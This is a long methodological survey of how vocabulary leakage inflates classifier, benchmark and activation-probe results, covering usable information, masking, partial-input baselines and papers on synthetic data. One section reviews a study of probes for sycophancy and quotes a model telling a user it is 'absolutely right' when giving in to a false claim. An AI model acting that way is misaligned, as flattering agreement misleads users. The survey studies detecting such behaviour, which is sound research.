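Accuracy depends on the number of labels, AUC compares two groups, and PMI concerns one word at a time. *Usable information* puts different checks on one scale. It is the drop in a family of models' uncertainty about the label when the models see the text:

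I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

X is the text, Y is the label and V is the model family, such as all logistic regressions on word counts. Uncertainty is the average −log₂ of the probability that a model assigns to the correct label. H_V(Y) is the lowest uncertainty that any model in V can reach without the text, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with the text.

For 12 equally common emotions, the uncertainty about a story's label without the text is log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. If the best word-counting classifier reduces this to 2 bits, word counts provide about 1.6 bits of information about the label. The maximum is about 3.6 bits, which would mean that word counts alone identify every label.

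Xu and colleagues introduced usable information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). It measures how much a reader with particular abilities can infer, which is what a test maker needs to know. Standard information theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, so it treats an encrypted message as highly informative about an opponent's plans, even for someone who has no hope of decrypting it. Similarly, a story may contain everything needed to infer guilt, but a program that only counts words could use almost none of it.

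Ethayarajh and colleagues extended the measure to single items in 2022. The value for one item is

log₂ p(correct label | text) − log₂ p(correct label)

If a word-counting classifier assigns "guilt" a probability of 0.9 for a guilt story, the story scores about 3.4 bits, and a test maker may want to rewrite it. If the probability is 0.02, the score is about −2.1 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which applies the measure, explains that a negative value means the model would do better by ignoring the text. A guilt story gets a negative score when its vocabulary suggests another emotion.

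Usable information also has a conditional version, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as the information usable beyond some other variable. A researcher could use it to estimate how much a full story helps a large model predict the label beyond what the word counts reveal. All these measures are estimates from trained models, so the leakage will look smaller than it is if the word-counting classifier had too little training data.

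### Masking words and retraining

The checks so far measure what is in the text. An experimenter can also measure how much a classifier depends on particular words by removing those words from the data and retraining it.

*When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* replaced all 64 label names and their common plurals with a single placeholder in the training texts, the test texts, and the texts used to set classification thresholds. The F1 of a classifier trained on real and synthetic patents fell from 0.702 to 0.654, so most of its performance evidently did not depend on the names.

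Masking both the training and test sets is important because a classifier trained on stories full of the word "guilty" and tested on stories without it may fail only because the texts have changed. Retraining on masked stories lets the classifier learn from whatever remains.

Masking words that reveal the label can fail to expose leakage because other words may reveal it too. If "guilty" and "conscience" usually occur together, a classifier that loses one can rely on the other, and its score will hardly change. A small drop therefore shows that the masked words weren't necessary, but the classifier may have used them before they were masked and may still rely on other vocabulary. An experimenter can also mask the words with the highest z-scores or the largest weights in a text-only classifier, but masking more words eventually starts to remove the events that make the story about guilt.

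The placeholder can also leak the label. With 64 labels and one placeholder, it shows only that the text named a label, not which one. In a test with only guilt and no-guilt stories, it could indicate the answer almost as well as the original word. Deleting whole items causes a similar problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, making it a clue that the answer is not contradiction.

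### Asking someone to guess

A person or a language model can read an item without its label and guess what it is about. This can catch leaks that word lists and word counts would miss, such as a plot that the generator uses only for guilt or a narrator who explains the moral.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022), one author edited 600 test items so that the correct answer changed, and the other labeled them without seeing the old answer or the intended new one. Their agreement, measured by *Cohen's kappa*, was 0.78 on one half of the items and 0.76 on the other. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.76 means that they agreed on about 88% of the items.

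A language model can do the same job more cheaply. Wu and colleagues prompted one to rate how strongly a concept was present in a text, from 0 to 2, and its ratings had an average AUC of 0.929.

Blind labeling mainly shows whether the labels are right, and a test with correct labels can still leak badly. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) argue in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that people who inspect examples one at a time can't see patterns that exist only across the whole dataset. For example, a hypothesis about people swimming in a pool can look fine by itself even if most such hypotheses in the dataset have the same label.

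A reader's guess is more informative when the reader sees only a part of the item that should not settle the question. For Daniel's story, this could be the title, the first sentence, or a list of the words in alphabetical order. If readers can name guilt from the first sentence, before Daniel has decided whether to leave a note, that sentence probably leaks the label. Hiding the premise uses the same idea, and a classifier can take the reader's place. Feng and colleagues describe the steps: choose the part, cut every training and test item down to it, train a new model from scratch, and test it.

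### What high and low scores prove

A high score from a text-only baseline proves that a system *could* pass the test by using vocabulary, but not that any particular system does. Researchers have disagreed about whether natural language inference systems do this.

Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. Three leading systems, which read both sentences, scored 92 to 93% on the easy SNLI pairs and 69 to 73% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that the systems relied heavily on giveaways. The gap is good evidence that the headline scores overstated the systems' ability, but the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons, and the systems' scores on them were still about twice what guessing would achieve.

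Gardner and colleagues tested reliance more directly by giving trained models only a single word as input. On SNLI, words with a high z for a label raised the models' average probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with low-z words. The models had therefore learned the associations, though they might still override them when given two full sentences.

Srikanth and Rudinger's edited items test this. In one original item, the premise has a little girl walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis has her riding her ox in a desert. They changed the premise so that she rides the ox through the Sahara, which changes the answer from contradiction to entailment. A classifier given only the hypothesis must repeat its earlier answer, so it fails. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, was given both sentences and got 75 to 90% of the edited items right for seven of the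 eight kinds of change. For the eighth, neutral pairs changed to entailments, it got only 42% right. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs".

Their experiment covers one model, two related datasets and 600 hand-edited items. A follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and data. A test maker who finds a high baseline therefore needs to examine the system itself, for instance by testing it on items whose vocabulary points to the wrong answer.

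Low scores are also easy to overinterpret, because a baseline can rule out only the cues it can use. To demonstrate this, Feng and colleagues made three copies of every SNLI pair, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance, although a classifier that uses the premise gets a perfect score. In a second version, they split the cue into two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Neither word alone reveals the label, so a premise-only classifier also fails to detect the leak.

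Combinations of words can also reveal labels in real data. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the pairs that had seemed hard. In one pair, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis said that a boy was crying. The classifier correctly chose contradiction, apparently because children in front of cameras tend to be smiling in the training data. A story generator could easily produce similar patterns. If "quiet" goes with guilt in stories about exams and with contentment in stories about holidays, checks that examine one word at a time may miss the leak.

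A low hypothesis-only score may also mean that the classifier or the data are poor. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* found that its new ways of collecting data had lower hypothesis-only scores than the standard method, but warned that the data might be worse and that the training sets were small. A small gap between the baseline and a full system doesn't always indicate leakage either. In the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, a system that read both sentences did little better than one that saw only the hypothesis, because the items were so difficult that reading the premise hardly helped, not because the hypotheses gave the answers away.

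A good guilt story should lead readers to guess guilt. If they can't, the generator has failed to express the construct, and removing the leakage has also removed the content. A correct guess is the hardest result to interpret, because readers may have noticed that Daniel damaged a car and drove away, or they may have noticed the word "conscience". Asking them to explain their choice can help, but people and language models don't always report accurately what led them to an answer. Comparing their results with a text-only baseline works better. If readers usually identify guilt but a baseline using word counts and vectors stays near chance, the vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain the readers' success.

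A word that predicts the label may be part of what the test should measure. Gururangan and colleagues note that "animal" predicts entailment partly because a dog really is an animal, and recognising this is properly part of the task. Gardner and colleagues take the stricter view that no single word should predict the answer in a test of language understanding, because a word's meaning depends on context. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but it can also be sarcastic or follow a "not". They accept that a program for sorting real reviews should use the word, but to test whether a machine understands how people express opinions, they would have "amazing" appear equally often in positive and negative reviews.

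## How far does leakage inflate text classifiers and benchmark scores?

A giveaway can raise a system's score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The effect depends on how much the system relies on the giveaway, and on how common the giveaway is in the test and in the text the system will later process.

### When leakage raises, lowers or reorders scores

Suppose that a system would get a share *a* of the items right if none of them had a giveaway. A share *c* of the items do have one, and the system uses it with probability *u*. If the giveaway always points to the right answer, then

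score = a + c · u · (1 − a)

Leakage can change which of two classifiers scores higher if one relies on it more than the other. For example, 80% of the stories in a generated test of guilt might contain "guilty" or a similar word that gives away the answer. If one classifier is right 70% of the time without using such words, and uses them in 20% of the stories that contain them, leakage raises its score from 0.70 to 0.75. If a second is right only 50% of the time without them but uses them in 90% of those stories, its score rises from 0.50 to 0.86. If only 10% of real texts contain such a word, the two classifiers score 0.71 and about 0.55 on real text, so the first is better there. If both relied on leakage equally, it would narrow the gap between them without reversing it.

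A classifier can learn to use a giveaway if its training texts contain it too, as they usually do when a researcher splits one generated collection into training and test sets. A large language model can use a giveaway such as "guilty" without this training, because it has already learned what the word means.

Leakage lowers a classifier's score when it is trained on leaky texts and tested on real ones, because the classifier has learned little besides the giveaway and its *a* stays low. It may even treat the absence of "guilty" as evidence against guilt, which would make its score on real text lower than the formula predicts.

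### Label names in synthetic patents

*When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* examines name leakage in training data. Its classifiers use the title, abstract and first claim of a patent on assistive technology to assign any of 64 labels. Six of these are broad, such as "Hearing", and 58 are narrow, such as "Smart Diapers". The smallest training set had 165 real patents, with two or three examples for most labels. Six open models then each wrote 22,000 to 28,000 synthetic documents.

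The researchers always tested on the same 2,051 real patents, so giveaways in the synthetic documents could not make the test easier. They could still affect the result, because real patents often name their labels too, and a classifier that learned to look for the names would sometimes be right.

The scores below are *micro F1*, which pools the decisions on all 64 labels before computing precision and recall. BERT-for-Patents is a small language model trained on patents, and ModernBERT is a newer general-purpose model.

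| Training set | BERT-for-Patents | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 165 real patents | 0.120 | 0.314 |
| The same patents, repeated to match the size of the enlarged set | 0.678 | 0.354 |
| Real patents plus the best synthetic set | 0.702 | 0.622 |
| The same, with label names masked in training and test texts | 0.654 | – |
| Real patents plus synthetic documents written without label names in the instruction | 0.593 | 0.417 |

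The researchers conclude that label names account for only a minority of the gain. Synthetic documents raised the score of BERT-for-Patents by 0.582. With the label names masked, they still raised it by 0.545, from a baseline of 0.109 with 165 real patents alone.

The gain is calculated correctly, but very little of it depends on synthetic text. Repeating the 165 real patents raised the score to 0.678, and about 16,500 rewordings of them gave 0.673. The classifier trained on 165 patents probably hadn't trained for long enough. It updated its weights once for every 16 texts, so ten passes through the small set gave about 110 updates, compared with about 1,400 in a single pass through the enlarged set.

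The best of the seven synthetic sets improved on repetition by only 0.024, which is close to the variation between training runs. There were seven sets because the researchers used one generator in two ways. Only three beat repetition, one of them by 0.001.

Masking the names lowered the score by 0.048, twice the synthetic documents' advantage over repetition. But the masked score of 0.654 can't fairly be compared with repetition's unmasked 0.678, because real patents contain label names too, and masking them would probably also hurt a classifier trained on repeated patents. If that classifier's score fell to 0.630, the synthetic documents would keep their full advantage of 0.024, but they would have none if it stayed at 0.654 or higher. The researchers don't report a masked run with repeated patents, so their results don't show how much of the advantage depends on the names.

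In another experiment, they removed the names from the generation prompts by replacing them in the instruction with "an unspecified assistive-technology domain" and deleting the line that listed each example patent's categories. With this generator, the BERT-for-Patents score fell from 0.693 with the names to 0.593 without them. That preserved 83% of the gain over 165 real patents. The paper says 86%, but that is the ratio of the two scores. None of the gain over repetition survived, because 0.593 is well below the 0.678 for repetition.

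This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of label names either. The researchers left the titles, abstracts and claims of the three example patents in each prompt unchanged. If half of these patents named a label, as is true of real patents in general, about seven in eight prompts still contained at least one label name. The generator could also copy other revealing words from the examples. In addition, a generator that isn't told the intended category may write documents that don't fit their labels, so some of the fall in the score may come from wrong labels.

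ModernBERT is a better test of the conclusion, because synthetic documents helped it far more than repetition did (0.622 against 0.354). When the names were removed from the instruction, its score first fell to 0.029. The researchers traced most of this drop to a numerical problem in the training software, and a run with different settings reached 0.417. That run still lost about three quarters of the advantage over repetition. The change of settings makes this share uncertain, and poorly fitting documents may again be part of the reason, but the result gives little reason to think that names are unimportant.

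The researchers also found that the 58 narrow labels kept 96 to 97% of the average gain per label, so synthetic documents help with more than the broad categories. This is little evidence for or against leakage, because a document can mention the names of narrow labels too.

The experiments suggest that BERT-for-Patents can make most of its correct classifications without seeing the exact label names. It is still unknown whether synthetic documents would be better than repeated real ones without those names, or what role vocabulary leakage plays.

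The study also found that BERT-for-Patents scored only 0.290 on real patents when trained on synthetic documents alone, less than half its score after training on an equal number of repeated real ones. Leakage may have contributed, but a simpler explanation is that three of the four kinds of prompt asked for question-and-answer documents, summaries or comparisons instead of patents.

### Generated versions of two reading tests

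Gill and colleagues studied the opposite case, where a language model writes the test and the systems under test have not trained on its output. They used two reading tests based on Wikipedia passages. CondaQA asks what follows from a negated statement, such as whether a man could play his guitar after a fire that destroyed nearly everything except the guitar. DROP requires counting, comparing or arithmetic. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions for the original passages. It also made small edits to passages or questions, and these edits should usually change the answer.

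Sixteen researchers in language processing judged 65% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58% of the human-written ones. For DROP, the figures were 81% and 78%. When comparing difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept only generated items that one of them considered valid and for which at least two of three hired readers agreed on the answer. Wrong answer keys are therefore unlikely to have distorted the results much.

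| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The CondaQA scores are accuracies, and the DROP scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one. On average, scores were about 7 points higher on the generated questions for CondaQA and 21 points higher for DROP.

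The paper doesn't show that leaked cues made the generated questions easier. Gill and colleagues suggest that these questions may contain systematic patterns or lack creativity, but they didn't test whether a model could answer them without the passage. Another good explanation for DROP is that the people who wrote the original questions had to find ones that an older model, BiDAF, got wrong, while GPT-4 Turbo had no such requirement. For CondaQA, the human-written questions were noticeably longer, which may have made them harder.

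One result counts against the simplest kind of leak, a giveaway in the question. CondaQA groups its items into bundles, each pairing one question with four versions of a passage that don't all have the same answer. A giveaway in the question can't help a model get a whole bundle right, but three of the five models got whole bundles right more often on the generated version. For o3-mini, the share rose from 42% to 52%. The edited passages could still contain giveaways.

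The ranking changed only on CondaQA, where scores rose less. GPT-4o went from last to first, and Llama went from first to last when only complete bundles counted. On DROP, scores rose sharply, but all five models stayed in the same order. The percentages suggest that each version had fewer than 50 bundles, so some of the reordering on CondaQA may be due to chance.

### Parole and probation in clinical notes

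*Large Language Model–Generated Synthetic Data for Parole and Probation Detection* (Mitra, Druhl and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case of reordering. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to write short excerpts of clinical notes that mention parole (supervised early release from prison) or probation (supervision instead of prison), and 7,579 remained after filtering. The systems had to classify each patient as currently on parole, currently on probation, or neither/unclear. The researchers tested the same systems on 1,517 of the generated excerpts and on 293 real, human-written notes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

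The table shows *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the three answers, in percent.

| System | Generated excerpts | Real notes |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the words "parole" and "probation" | 50.6 | 76.5 |
| Logistic regression trained on generated excerpts | 89.9 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B without examples | 78.3 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with generated examples and step-by-step reasoning | 91.7 | 87.2 |

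Logistic regression, the simple classifier behind many text-only baselines, beat the word search by 39 points on generated excerpts but lost to it by 21 points on real notes. It also beat Llama without examples on the generated excerpts but did much worse than Llama on real notes. Anyone who tested only on generated text would have chosen the wrong system. However, including some of the generated excerpts as examples in Llama's prompt improved its results on real notes.

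Name leakage can't explain the logistic regression's high score. About a quarter of the generated excerpts deny that the patient is on parole or probation, and others place it in the past or future, so a classifier that relied only on the words "parole" and "probation" would make many mistakes. The classifier must have learned other wording, perhaps the way GPT-4o-mini phrases denials and dates. Some of that wording is legitimate evidence, but the rest may be peculiar to the generator, and the scores don't show how much each contributes.

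The collections also differ in ways unrelated to leakage. Generated excerpts average 15 words, while real notes average 729. Mitra and colleagues therefore cut the real notes into short overlapping segments, about 18 per note, and combined the answers, so a few false alarms could make the result for a whole note wrong. The word search benefits from the absence of denials in the real collection, and even more from the way the notes were chosen, since the researchers found at least half of them partly by searching for "parole" and "probation". The true advantage of the word search is therefore probably smaller than 21 points.

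### Case summaries written after the diagnosis

Tests of medical AI sometimes reveal the diagnosis through hindsight. Researchers test diagnostic systems on past hospital cases, often using summaries that a language model wrote from patient records. Each summary should contain only what a doctor could have known at the start, but the records date from after the diagnosis was known.

In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) recreated this process with records from one US hospital. Qwen2.5-14B wrote the summaries, then rejected about 35% of them for stating the diagnosis. Of the summaries that passed, 47% still contained a word from the diagnosis. For comparison, the researchers built a second version of each case from the patient's sex, main complaint, vital signs on arrival and earlier medical history.

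Four open language models chose the diagnosis from 50 categories. They were right 39.7% of the time with the summaries and 25.4% with the second version, a gap of about 14 points. The gap was 11 points when the experiment was repeated with other patients under rules fixed in advance. Style explains little of the gap, because accuracy rose by only 1.5 points when the same generator rewrote the second version as a narrative.

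The names of the diagnoses don't explain the gap either. Deleting them from both versions lowered accuracy by about 4 points on each and left the gap at 15 points. A text-only classifier trained on the summaries relied mostly on symptoms, synonyms and abbreviations. "Melena", the medical term for black, tarry stools, pointed to gastrointestinal bleeding, and "flatus" pointed to a blocked intestine.

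Such words may not be leakage. A doctor could have learned about black stools by asking the patient, and the hospital database has no notes from that first conversation. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, since some of it may come from information that a fair test should include.

When they replaced the diagnosis names with a placeholder, the accuracy of the text-only classifier rose from 49.1% to 52.5%. Deleting the names left it almost unchanged, at 49.5%. The placeholder was the same for every diagnosis, but how often and where it appeared probably differed between diagnoses, enough to give some of them away. The patent researchers also used a single placeholder, so their masked score of 0.654 may be slightly too high.

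Information about the diagnosis seems to leak much less into numbers. Some tests use a language model to invent laboratory results missing from the records, and the model is often given the diagnosis. When the prompt included the diagnosis, a classifier trained on real results scored at most 1.4 points higher at identifying the disease from the invented ones.

Zhu and colleagues also tested six AI agents that could order real examination results before giving a diagnosis. All six scored higher when they started from the summary, by 7 points on average. Only two agents, whose scores were close, swapped places in the ranking. The gap between the best and worst agent was 15 points with the summaries and 16 with the second version. This is roughly what the formula predicts when giveaways help all the systems to a similar degree.

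## Do detectors of a model's internal concepts learn the concept or its vocabulary?

Word searches, text classifiers and chatbots receive a test item as text, while a probe receives a language model's activations. This usually doesn't protect the probe from giveaway words, because activations carry information about the words of a text as well as anything the model has inferred from them, and a probe can fit its training labels with either.

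### How a probe comes to rely on words

Researchers often train probes on generated texts, some with the concept and some without. The simplest method, *difference-in-means*, works like Barenholtz's story directions, but with activations in place of word vectors:

direction = mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it

score(text) = activation of the text · direction

The direction picks up everything that differs on average between the two groups. Suppose a model's activations record guilt and guilt words along two perpendicular directions, and the record of the words is twice as strong. Let C be 1 if a story involves guilt and 0 if not, and let V be 1 if it contains guilt words. If 90% of the guilt stories and 5% of the others contain such words, then

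score = C + 2² × (0.90 − 0.05) × V = C + 3.4 V

The strength of 2 counts twice because it affects both the direction and the activation of the story being scored.

On new stories from the same generator, this probe has an AUC of 0.995, compared with 0.925 for a classifier that uses only V. The probe does detect guilt, but it gives a score of 3.4 to an innocent story that contains "guilty" and only 1 to a guilt story without such words. On a test made up of these two kinds of story, its AUC would be 0.

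Many probes use logistic regression, which would favour C in this example because C predicts the label perfectly. A real model's representation of guilt predicts the label less reliably, so the regression also gives weight to anything else that helps predict it. Anthropic's researchers kept the concept's name out of the training stories for their emotion directions, but this removes only some of the words that can help predict the label.

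Reading a deeper layer of the model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear classifiers to recover each input token from the activations at different layers. Tokens were harder to recover from the middle layers, yet surface wording also caused the most errors there on two sets of test items.

The usual checks on probes test whether a probe finds information in the activations or has learned the task by itself, so they can miss vocabulary leakage. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes two such checks, retraining the probe on shuffled labels and reducing the number of values it can use. A probe that responds only to the word "guilty" could pass both, because its accuracy would fall when the labels no longer matched the word, and it needs very few values to detect one word. Comparing the probe with a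 text-only baseline is a more direct check for vocabulary leakage.

### A narrow lead in AXBENCH

Wu and colleagues made this comparison in AXBENCH for 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts are short descriptions, such as "Biographical information about a person". GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples by answering ordinary instructions in ways that included the concept. The researchers prompted it to avoid copying words from the concept's definition "if possible", and allowed answers that weren't fully coherent. They trained each detector on 72 positive and 72 negative examples per concept.

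A detector could tell the positive examples from the ordinary negatives in several ways without learning the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and the Gemma models wrote the negatives, so a detector could learn to distinguish their styles. The positives also answer instructions from the concept's genre (text, code or mathematics), whereas 70% of the negatives answer instructions from general text. A detector for C++ syntax could therefore do fairly well by recognising any code.

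For the evaluation, Wu and colleagues added *hard negatives*, which use a related word in another sense. GPT-4o-mini listed words related to the concept, looked for unrelated meanings of those words, and wrote texts with them. For the concept "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts", a hard negative might discuss the roots of a tree. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the positives, so recognising its style doesn't help a detector tell the two apart. None of the hard negatives appeared in the training data.

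The table gives the average AUC over the 500 concepts at each layer.

| Detector | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |

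Difference-in-means ranked about 5.8% of pairs wrongly, compared with 8.6% for word counts, so the activations helped. But someone who saw only the 0.942 score would probably overestimate how much. The probes could also use the biases in generated text that help the word counter.

The hard negatives don't rule out vocabulary as an explanation. A text about tree roots contains "soil" and "leaves", while one about mathematical roots contains "square" and "equation", so a classifier that only counts words can often tell them apart. The averages also combine ordinary and hard negatives, so they don't show whether a detector does poorly on the hard ones.

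Some of the word counter's success is legitimate, however. The concept descriptions were generated automatically, by a process that Wu and colleagues describe as skewed towards individual tokens and away from more abstract ideas. A concept like "References to rental services and associated equipment" consists mostly of its vocabulary. The result is weaker evidence about guilt or deception, which can be present without any typical words.

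AXBENCH also tests *steering*, which means adding a direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. The steered model answers an unrelated instruction, and a language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. The final score combines the three ratings. Difference-in-means scored 0.239 and the linear probe 0.098, though their AUCs were almost equal. A direction can evidently detect a concept well without having much influence on the model's output. Steering can't fully separate a concept from its vocabulary either, because a direction that only made "guilty" and "conscience" more likely would probably raise the rating for the presence of guilt.

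### What the follow-up changed

The last row of the table concerns *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn without labels to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Someone must then work out what each feature represents, and language models had written the descriptions used in AXBENCH. These features did much worse than word counts at detection and scored 0.165 at steering.

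Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, revised the earlier conclusion about steering. They labeled features by matching them to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Features selected and labeled this way steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, had in the original benchmark, although prompting still worked better.

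They didn't repeat the detection test or the comparison with word counts, so their results don't change the gap between 0.942 and 0.914. The results do suggest that poor labels partly caused the autoencoders' bad performance. A version of their method that chose features only by how well they matched the tags, without checking the features' effect on the model's output, was nearly as good at steering, which is some reassurance about learning from human-written text.

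### When training and test texts come from the same source

In AXBENCH, the generator was given the concept it had to express. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) labeled its examples after they were written, yet their vocabulary was just as revealing. GPT-5-mini wrote the start of each conversation, in which a user makes a false claim or expresses a strong opinion and an assistant disagrees. The researchers added one of ten stock objections, such as "That's not correct", and had Gemma 3 12B or Llama 3.1 8B write the next reply. GPT-5 then judged whether the reply gave in to the user. The final collection had 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples for each model and type of conversation, with equal average lengths.

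The probes read the activations at the end of the last reply, and the text-only baseline was logistic regression on TF-IDF word counts. The last column shows the results for probes trained on the other type of conversation.

| Model and test | Word counts (AUC) | Probe (AUC) | Probe trained on the other type (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, factual claims | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Gemma, opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
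| Llama, factual claims | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

Gemma's habitual phrasing makes its sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies easy for the word counter to tell apart. One of its sycophantic replies begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", while both of the paper's non-sycophantic examples begin "Okay, I understand you disagree." Baez and colleagues accept that the Gemma probe may partly rely on such features, but argue that the Llama probe must capture at least a little information that isn't in the text. The Llama probe's 0.08 lead on opinions shows that it uses something the word counter misses, but this could be word order or the meaning of a phrase, both of which are in the text.

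"You're right" is a fair clue in this test, since giving in to someone largely consists of saying such things. A bigger problem is that the user is always wrong in the factual conversations, so agreement is always sycophantic and the test can't distinguish a probe for sycophancy from a probe for agreement. Conversations in which the user correctly objects to a mistake would separate the two.

The last column also has more than one possible explanation. Baez and colleagues conclude that Llama represents the two types of sycophancy differently, while Gemma represents them similarly. Steering experiments support this, but they use directions from the same texts. Llama might instead just use different words when it concedes a fact and when it adopts an opinion. Training the word counter on one type and testing it on the other would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers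 compared it with the probes only within each type.

Probes can also modestly outperform a word-based classifier on human-written texts. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, used 4,000 short descriptions of emotional situations written by crowd workers, 400 for each of ten emotions. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B and tested them on a held-out 20% of the descriptions. The best probe identified 63.6% of the emotions correctly, compared with 54.6% for a TF-IDF classifier and 10% for guessing.

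The lead of 9 percentage points is unlikely to be chance with 800 test items, but word counts account for most of the improvement over guessing. Some descriptions nearly name the emotion, such as one labeled "afraid" that begins "I was scared". Others convey it through events, such as "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball", labeled "angry". Neither classifier was likely to get close to 100%, because some of the ten emotions, such as afraid and terrified or angry and furious, are often too similar to distinguish in a short description.

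### When the test texts come from somewhere else

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained on generated texts but tested on outside collections. They wanted to detect conversations in which a language model's response could have serious consequences. They had GPT-4o write pairs of situations, one with high stakes and one with low, such as a chemical plant polluting the sea and a school compost project losing its volunteers. They then told it to write a message for each situation, making the two messages as similar as possible.

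The researchers had adopted this process because GPT-4o's earlier texts relied too heavily on particular words. They also used a word-count classifier to find the most revealing words and removed the texts that those words dominated. About 8,000 texts remained, and a word-count classifier still labeled 88.9% of the training data correctly. The words that most strongly indicated high stakes included "crisis", "crucial" and "emergency". Those for low stakes included "minor", "simple" and "whiskers", the last presumably because many low-stakes texts were about pets.

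The probe read one layer of Llama 3.3 70B and learned which tokens to give more weight. Its AUC was above 0.99 on held-out generated texts and averaged 0.916 on six other collections, including medical notes, posts about mental health and harmful requests to chatbots. The researchers' best word-statistics classifier, trained on the same generated texts, did far worse than the probe on these collections, though the paper shows the margin only in a chart.

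Word frequencies help to explain why. McKenzie and colleagues measured how far each collection's word frequencies were from those of the training texts, using KL divergence, which is 0 when the frequencies are identical. It was 0.02 for the held-out generated texts and between 0.82 and 2.50 for the outside collections. A word counter can't use words that were absent from its training texts. But Llama's pretraining included "intubated", for example, in descriptions of other medical emergencies, so its activations may already resemble those for texts that the probe has learned to flag.

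Part of the probe's lead may therefore come from handling vocabulary better. Averaged static word vectors also connect related words, so they would have been a useful intermediate baseline. The lead doesn't show that activations reveal something a reader of the text couldn't find, either. The same Llama model, when prompted to classify the text, had an average AUC of 0.929, slightly above the probe's. The probe's main advantage is that it adds almost no computation when the model is already processing the conversation.

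GPT-4o labeled both the training texts and the outside collections, so the probe may have partly learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's labels about 87% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other (78%).

### When the words point to the wrong answer

A word counter becomes less useful when the vocabulary is new, and it can do worse than guessing when the vocabulary is misleading. McKenzie and colleagues wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts to see what would fool their probe. It flagged a message from someone who had collected a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases like "minor wound" sometimes lowered the probe's score for a serious case. Both "emergency" and "minor" were among the word counter's strongest clues in the training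 data. The probe did much better than the word counter overall, but it had evidently learned some of the same associations.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a larger effect in probes for malicious requests. The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a running Python program. The paper concludes that the probes mainly learn trigger words and the typical form of an instruction. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all did well on data like their training data and much worse on data from other sources.

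In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested probes and text-only baselines on the same misleading items. Before the model begins to answer, their probes predict the answers to three yes-or-no questions about a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether fulfilling it would change something in the world, such as by booking a flight. A prediction counts as correct only if all three answers are right, which would happen 12.5% of the time by guessing.

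The researchers trained every classifier on 1,600 requests, half from a collection based mainly on existing benchmarks and half written by GPT-5-mini. The generated requests came in groups of eight, one for each combination of answers. Each group shared the same broad scenario, which made it harder to predict the answers from the topic. The main test had 920 requests, some from new subject areas or other benchmarks.

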